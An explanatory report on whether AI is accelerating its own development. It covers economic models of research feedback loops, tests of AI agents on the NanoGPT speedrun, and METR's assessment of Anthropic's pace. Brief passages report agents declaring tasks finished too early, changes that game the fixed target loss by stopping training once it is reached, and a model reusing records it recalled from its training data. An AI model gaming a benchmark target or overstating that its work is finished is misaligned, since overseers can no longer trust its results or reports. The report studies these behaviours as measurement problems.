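Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. They count an improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI researchers would. In a run with the median values, an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. With the ceiling 44 doublings away, the doubling time falls to about 10 days and then starts to rise. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year and about five times in the second.

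At the earlier pace, those 26 doublings would have taken six and a half years. Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent AI progress to software, so they would count this as a little over three years of overall progress. They repeated the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges, and found these chances:

| Overall progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
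|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Accounting for the time it takes to train new models hardly changes these results. In one version of the simulation, developers must halve the length of training runs each time the pace of progress doubles, sacrificing some of their software gains to do so. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year stays about the same.

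Davidson and Houlden make a more important assumption about experiments, setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1. If the true elasticity is lower, a shortage of experiments could end the acceleration well before software nears its ceiling. But the simulation also holds compute constant, and a company that kept buying chips would progress faster.

### More tasks and cheaper work

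Measuring AI software by a single level means treating a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI objected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

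Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A model that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

People and AI systems divide the tasks so as to produce as much research as possible. Each task needs the others, so neglecting one holds back the whole. Let L be human labour, X be AI labour measured in human researchers, and u be the share of tasks that only people can do. Two limits then apply:

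research output ≤ L + X

research output ≤ L / u^(1/(1−σ))

The first limit is the total amount of labour. The second is how much the human staff could produce with unlimited AI labour, and it rises as u shrinks. σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The table shows the resulting research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone.

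| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the human staff | 4.2 | 10 |
| 900 times the human staff | 5.8 | 200 |

If AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises output only from 4.2 to 5.8, because people can't keep up with the other half. If AI labour is fixed at nine times the human staff, output can't rise above 10 even if AI learns to do more tasks, because the same AI labour has to cover more work. Output reaches 200 only when AI labour grows and AI also learns to do more tasks.

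Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each of the two kinds of improvement, and both returns must exceed 1 for runaway progress. The kind with the lower return eventually determines the overall pace, however fast the other improves.

The efficiency returns are analogous to r. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff (0.86) gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from the simulations of 0.45 to 2.52.

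The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The price of running open-weight models gets half the weight, and the other three get a sixth each. One of those three counts only the small part of historical progress that Gundlach and colleagues found did not depend on scale, which gives a logarithmic growth rate of 0.09. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26, while using it alone would cut them to 0.1. This estimate arguably deserves more weight, because developers with a fixed number of chips could not count on savings that grow with compute.

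Estimating the capability returns takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. METR's data imply that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

To estimate how much more research work AI can do as its time horizon grows, we also need to know how that work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli fitted a power law to tasks that METR had timed people on. On this fit, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If AI could do half the work at first, it could do 80% after one doubling and 92% after two.

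The capability returns are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Here 1.31 is the exponent of the fitted power law, 0.46 is the share due to software, 1.93 is the logarithmic growth rate of the time horizon, and 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff. The interval is very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The exponent is estimated from only 15 tasks, which are between 4 and 18.5 hours long. Including all tasks over one hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. The result therefore assumes that long projects resemble a few much shorter tasks.

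Tadepalli sampled all the inputs from their ranges 200,000 times. The capability and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, which would mean a software intelligence explosion. Only the capability returns exceeded 1 in 37% of the draws, only the efficiency returns did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, and some of the growth rates come from different periods. A more reliable finding is that efficiency is probably the weaker factor, since it had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

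The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training new models or for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. This omission makes an explosion look easier to reach. The model also assumes that people always remain necessary for some tasks, and it gives no special role to AI that chooses research directions better than any human. Both of these simplifications could make an explosion look harder to reach.

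### Measuring the whole feedback loop

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used a more general method that follows an improvement around the loop and considers how strongly each step affects the next. Each effect is expressed as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1, so one low elasticity can prevent acceleration even when several others are high.

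Their main loop has three links:

- More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. They estimate that efficiency and research input both tripled each year, so the elasticity is about 1.
- More efficient algorithms make AI more capable. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- More capable AI adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence on this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

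For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which is about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive, the loop would be just at the threshold of sustaining itself.

Recent gains in research productivity seem too small to outrun diminishing returns. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.5 instead of the 2 it needs, so the feedback loop would have a little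 over half the required strength.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it relies on people's judgements of their own productivity. Research also speeds up by less than human productivity rises, because it depends on compute as well as labour.

An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase in the gain per point, however. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

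The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Epoch AI's author guesses for all training combined, with the same growth in research input, the first elasticity would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7% per point, below the rough estimate of 9%. This calculation can't settle the question until laboratories publish better data on their efficiency and research spending.

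Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the self-improvement loop to work. A laboratory's progress in optimising code could therefore accelerate rapidly while its models improved much more slowly at work that is hard to check or has little good training data. Narrow progress might still spread to broad capabilities, for example if AI discovered an algorithm that let models learn new skills from very little data.

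### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam makes a stronger sceptical case in his September 2026 essay, which estimates that the feedback loop is roughly five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence, partly because returns diminish sharply and real research is harder than benchmarks. He also argues that laboratories may need better AI just to maintain their current pace, because each advance is harder than the last.

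Much of the gap between this estimate and the previous one may come from different assumptions about how much AI raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace Anthropic's fourfold gain in the same formula, the loop is about 3.6 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much AI now helps researchers, which laboratories could measure.

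Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher, uses "lossy self-improvement" for a loop in which AI helps build better AI but friction uses up part of the gain at each step. METR notes that Lambert reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while others use it for any feedback. People who agree about what is happening may therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

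A lossy loop can still speed up progress while a company keeps adding people and chips. If the loop has strength f, each gain leads to another f times as large, so software eventually grows 1/(1 − f) times as fast as it would without feedback. Naam estimates that f is between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make growth 11% to 25% faster. At 0.56, the value implied by Anthropic's fourfold gain, growth would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast. But if the company stopped adding people and chips, growth would gradually slow.

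In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any possible obstacle overwhelming. Forecasters are similarly uncertain. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029.

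Revenue could also make up for a weak software loop. More capable AI brings in money, which a company can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this adds to the feedback from research, so the combined loop could exceed the threshold even if software alone did not. Progress through the combined loop would probably be slower than a software intelligence explosion because companies need time to raise money and build data centres.

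Naam acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic about an explosion but doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects ordinary progress to make AI superhuman at most or all tasks fairly soon. Even if he is right about where AI ends up, a sudden acceleration would leave governments and companies much less time to adapt.

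### How a real acceleration can fade

Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which the loop sustains itself for a time and then weakens. They expect these because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second process's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%. Cutting it to a tenth again saves only 4.5% of the original total, and no further progress on it can reduce the total below half. The rapid gains end unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

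Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. AI may make quick progress on such problems because it can easily check whether a change worked. The early gains would then be weak evidence of how well AI could design new architectures, where each test takes much longer.

Tadepalli's model allows another kind of temporary acceleration, because the slower of the two improvements sets the pace only in the long run. A rapid increase in the number of tasks AI can do may speed up research for a while, even if efficiency returns are below 1. As AI takes over more of the work, the amount of AI labour matters more, and slow efficiency gains eventually slow progress. Some of the 37% of draws in which only the capability returns were high enough could therefore include a temporary acceleration.

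Fixed compute could end an acceleration even if AI kept inventing better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a new algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. With the number of chips fixed, capabilities would stop improving once new algorithms needed more compute than those chips could supply. But developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips might look instead for methods that make better use of small training runs.

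The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits progress. If training runs or other steps keep it above some fixed minimum, progress could still be faster than exponential as long as the improvements kept growing, but it couldn't become infinite in a finite time. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

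## How soon do AI agents run out of gains on a real research task?

Whether AI can speed up its own development depends partly on how much research AI agents can do without people, and AI labs publish little data on that. Outside researchers have therefore tested agents on the public task of training a small language model as fast as possible. In one test in 2026, the best agents made training about 1% to 1.5% faster with budgets of up to $10,000 each. People would have achieved the same for roughly $2,500 to $3,750. Newer models have since done better on a related task.

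### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants train it on a fixed collection of web text, on eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss falls to 3.28. They can change almost anything else, including the network's design, the training algorithm and the low-level code. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

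METR (2026) sorted the improvements in the first 77 records by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas a further 3 times, and new inventions a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon, a training algorithm that developers have since used in much larger models), compared with a third of the later ones. An AI system shares credit with a person for four of the 77 records. METR considered none of the four especially deep, but thought they looked much like other recent records. In one, the AI system noticed that a setting in the code had had no effect for months.

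Few research problems make marginal gains this easy to measure. The target and the hardware are fixed, a training run takes less than two minutes, and anyone can read the code behind each record. Progress has also come in many small steps rather than occasional leaps, so researchers can estimate how much work a typical gain takes.

However, the model in this task is tiny by the standards of leading laboratories. Kimi K2, which was trained with Muon, has about 8,000 times as many parameters. Some of the most valuable methods, like the transformer, help much more at large scale, and a trick that saves a second here may be useless elsewhere. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which is probably less true where a single test can cost millions of dollars. People have also spent two years removing the easy inefficiencies, so an agent that finds little to improve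 in the latest record might still find a lot in less polished code.

### What people pay for one percent

To compare agents' spending with the cost of human progress, METR (2026) interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. Six of those records had taken 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind the records from their code and discussions, which gave about 10 hours for each 1%. These estimates were too low for the six records the contributors had described, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

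The true figure could easily be twice as high. The 95% interval for the scaling factor alone, 1.07 to 2.62, implies a cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. One contributor also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records, compared with the average of 24 hours of direct work per record in the interviews. METR left out this time and the work behind any published research that the contributors used. It also left out the cost of chips, but the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records.

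The cost of a 1% gain hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the research equation, this would put idea difficulty (β) close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The cost had already risen once. It was about $200 during the first 18 records, when contributors were mostly importing known methods. The contributors said that good ideas had since become harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

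### Ten thousand dollars of agent work

METR summarises an agent's ability with its expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which spending on the agent yields at least as much improvement as spending the same amount on people. METR treats the improvement from people as a straight line that rises 1% for every $2,500. An agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, so the line eventually overtakes it. An agent that outperformed people at every budget would have no finite horizon.

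METR tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and on experiments using 32 chips. The software running the agents prompted them to continue, because they often declare a task finished too early. Training times vary by chance, so METR afterwards reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times.

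The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, so their expenditure horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows the results for the two best models, including their horizons under three assumptions about human costs.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed speedup | About 1% | About 1.5% |
| Share of the speedup worth adopting | About 50% | About 60% |
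| Horizon if a 1% gain costs people $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| Horizon if it costs $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Horizon if it costs $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The horizon is very sensitive to the cost of human research. If people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, the agents would be the better choice only for the first $120 to $160 of spending. The $14,400 figure is more than any agent spent, so it seems to be based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with a larger budget.

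At METR's main estimate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of 4%, well over twice the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved. The agents ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much. Even if Opus 4.8 had found its gain for free, its horizon would have been only $3,750.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to adopt, although they accounted for a smaller share of the speedup. He particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of training. Most of the other changes were what he called "fiddling with knobs" and were less likely to help with other models. Some took advantage of the target loss of 3.28, for example by stopping as soon as the loss reached it.

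For the newer models, the speedup rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of the budget therefore added about the same gain, whereas people's gains grew by a roughly constant amount with every $2,500 spent. The agents were still improving the code, but further progress was becoming very expensive.

### Apples within reach

An agent that is better value than a person at $1,000 may not be better value at $10,000, even if the larger budget buys ten copies of it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can eventually reach all of them, while an agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower ones. Once those are gone, adding copies of the same agent produces no further improvements.

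Suppose a share q of the improvements is within the agent's reach. A and H are the money spent on agents and people, and a and h are how quickly each finds improvements. In slightly different notation from the original, the share still undiscovered is

e^(−hH) × (q × e^(−aA) + 1 − q)

More spending on agents shrinks the term with q but does not change 1 − q. In the invented example below, the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and searches ten times as fast as a person for the same money (a = 1 and h = 0.1 per $1,000).

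| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone | Found by the agent, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

The expenditure horizon here is just over $5,000, but the best plan is to switch from the agent to people after about $1,800, when the next dollar spent on either would find the same amount of improvement. By then the agent has found a third of all the improvements, which would have cost about $4,000 in human work. So the agent is well worth using, even though people still have to find most of the rest.

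Doubling the agent's budget from $5,000 to $10,000 adds less than half a percentage point. A better model that could reach 60% of the improvements would add as much as 20 points. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect a burst of progress after each new generation of models, followed by a return to the human pace. Standard models of automated research predict a lasting acceleration instead, because they represent software as a single number and don't track which improvements are left.

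The gains also depend on who has already worked on the code. An agent should do better on code that only people have optimised than on code that similar agents have already tried to improve. Record 78 included some improvements by AI, so METR's results may understate what its agents could do on code that only people had worked on.

Agents could still improve themselves in this model if each gain in AI research extended the reach of the next generation. Suppose 100 improvements extend an agent's reach by one metre. If the next metre of the tree holds 120 improvements, picking them all extends the reach by another 1.2 metres, and progress accelerates for as long as the tree stays that dense. If each metre holds only 80, each step is shorter than the last. We don't know how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, so we can't use the model to say which case is more likely.

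METR's results fit this picture only roughly. A fixed reach implies that an agent's curve should flatten, but the newer models were still making slow progress after spending thousands of dollars. The picture also leaves out the cost of experiments and the possibility that people and agents work better together. The paper that proposes it gives uncertain estimates of how far agents could get in March 2026, equating their work to about a week of professional effort in one passage and about a month in another. METR's best result was lower, at $3,300, which buys 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour.

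### More time or a better model?

The company Prime Intellect has run much longer tests on another track of the speedrun, where contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. They can change only the training algorithm, its schedules, the model's initial values and some settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which used about 14,000 hours of chip time. When the agents started, the best public result was 3,225 steps, according to the company's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. The Opus agent eventually reached 2,930.

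People contributed to that improvement. Bakouch (2026) recounts in *the era of (auto) research* that the agents lost the record during the experiment, so the company restarted them from the newer human results. The best of those took 2,990 steps, so the agents improved on human work by 60 steps, or 2%. This suggests that human discoveries can enable agents to make new improvements, an effect that Cunningham and Shetty mention but leave out of their equations.

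Prime Intellect later ran 153 tests with 18 models, including several that METR did not test. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best result and its result after 24 hours. Lower numbers are better, and the published percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
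| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |

Both a better model and more time helped. Fable 5 got slightly further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three, but then took more than a week to save as many steps again. Opus 4.8 saved 110 steps on the first day and 162 over the next two, so its daily gains had only begun to shrink.

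These results are harder to interpret than METR's. The table shows each model's best run, which favours models that had more or longer attempts. Prime Intellect also measured progress in steps rather than dollars, and without a human cost for each step we can't calculate an expenditure horizon. The results still show that METR's figures, which come from models released before Opus 5 and Fable 5, may already be out of date.

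Evidence from other tasks also suggests that newer models mainly expand what agents can do. METR (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mostly by completing more tasks, more reliably, rather than by working more efficiently. Folkerts and colleagues tested agents on simulated cyberattacks and found that newer models probably both completed more and worked more efficiently.

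Anthropic's test of training code shows a much larger improvement. Its models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that this training runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Anthropic's reported speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. These figures show how much the models improved, but not how much more either model could have done with a larger budget. The starting code must also have been very inefficient for an agent to make it 52 times faster. A model could do extremely well on this test and still improve a program by only 1% if experts had already been refining it for two years.

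An earlier benchmark, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents could repeat human discoveries. Agents got the code for one NanoGPT record and had to match the next, for 19 of the early records. If people had cut the time from 200 seconds to 180, an agent that reached 190 would score 50%. The agents, based on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled even with detailed descriptions of the improvement.

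The benchmark gave every search method the same number of attempts, so its overall result provides little evidence about how much a larger budget helps. It would also be hard to use the benchmark to measure progress since then. When METR started newer models from record 12, Opus 4.7 recalled later records from its training data and applied them, so METR excluded those runs from its main results.

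### When agents leave money unspent

A larger budget can't help an agent that is unable to use it well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). For each question, an agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate allowance for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

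The agents handled all the engineering and began with ideas similar to those of the human researchers, but abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their own automated reviewer never rated the papers good enough to accept. They mostly responded to its criticism by adding caveats to their claims.

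Kirgis and colleagues also tested whether more time would help by extending the deadline by 24 hours. One agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and the other submitted another draft that its own reviewer considered too weak. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions when it used different software. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the results suggest that poor judgement limited these agents more than their budgets did, at least on questions without a score to optimise.

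### Have discoveries sped up?

If agents were already finding many improvements, we might expect public records to be broken more often. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in software security, mathematics and optimisation. Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws between January and early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Mathematical discovery has probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure.

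Progress did not clearly accelerate on any of the seven optimisation problems, which included the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. An AI system cut the record for training a small image classifier by 23%, but people had made comparable gains before. METR found the lack of acceleration puzzling because several groups had reported that AI could beat the best human solutions to such problems.

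Different budgets may explain part of the contrast. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Large programs also contain many separate flaws, so an agent with limited ability can keep finding new ones for longer. In cURL, a common tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI in 2026 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21, as we would expect if AI was mostly finding the easier ones.

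The public data could also miss progress in AI research itself. Companies announce few of their optimisations and have good reason to keep the best ones secret. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, but such announcements do not show how much the company spent or how many attempts failed.

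## Are returns falling inside the leading laboratories?

Companies keep most of their research gains private, but Anthropic allowed METR to study its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Progress at Anthropic therefore does not appear to be leveling off. The returns to its research could still be falling, because the inputs have also grown quickly, and Anthropic has withheld most of the figures needed to tell.

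### Eleven weeks of access

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests for data that it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

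Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, mentions two complications. Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

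Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

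### From benchmark scores to a factor of 1.9

The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates it from internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and puts the later trend at about 29 points a year. The earlier rate would then be about 15. On the public index, a gain of five points roughly doubles the time horizon. If the same rule holds for Anthropic's version, the time horizon of its models used to grow about eightfold a year and now grows more than fiftyfold, because it doubles almost six times a year instead of three.

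The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes and how it draws the trend.

| Data and trend | Later growth as a multiple of earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| One-off jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper trend (dprkay) | 1.63 |
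| The same, but the trend steepens ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 |

The date of the break matters most when few models follow it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated a factor of 1.86 if the trend had changed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it had changed at Opus 4.6. The larger figure mostly reflected a single jump of about eight points in two months. METR's estimate is less fragile because it had half a year of further models.

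Some of those models are unreleased, however, so outsiders can't test them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says these newer models explain why its estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

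Including the unreleased models is reasonable because they are the latest evidence of how fast the company is moving. But the comparison is fair only if every model is dated the same way. A chart that dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training would place the newer ones too early and make the trend look too steep.

dprkay's version, with a jump at Mythos and a moderately steeper trend afterwards, also fits the points well. An unusually large model could cause a jump, while a steeper trend needs a cause that continues. dprkay thinks that the acceleration was closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached about twofold only recently.

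The estimate falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included, and this result is harder to interpret. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights the fall. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the real acceleration is presumably smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.4 figure could be misleading. METR would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or near 3, and its team members disagreed.

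All these figures describe tasks with clear answers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that developers use reinforcement learning to train models on this kind of task, so the scores may rise faster than the abilities that research requires. METR lists the same concern and adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also notes that the index could understate progress, since it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

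### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before if it didn't have AI's help.

METR argues partly by elimination. It considered an acceleration surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, some other input would probably have to grow a great deal to cause one. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but Anthropic's use of AI in research did expand. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Staff said that AI mostly assists people rather than doing research alone. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though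 researchers described early signs that it soon might.

METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. It does not claim that AI started the acceleration.

An argument by elimination can fail if it omits an alternative, and readers can't see the full list of alternatives here. METR's public report quotes 11 researchers, by dprkay's count. Two of them credited new staff, which one considered the main cause and the other considered one of the top two. Another researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

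### Chips for experiments and agents

Laboratories use chips for more than training. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic also uses compute to run the AI that writes code, designs experiments and generates training data. Every leading laboratory has greatly expanded this use since METR's baseline period. According to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures, the highest-spending tenth of the company's researchers each used at least $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier.

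Other critics also work for Anthropic's competitors. Hyperdimensional names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. The sceptics' objections included the lack of published evidence and the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute. Holtz and Krier were giving personal opinions, though their employers have an interest in the subject. But the argument about compute does not depend on who makes it, and the most detailed version comes from Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI.

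Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

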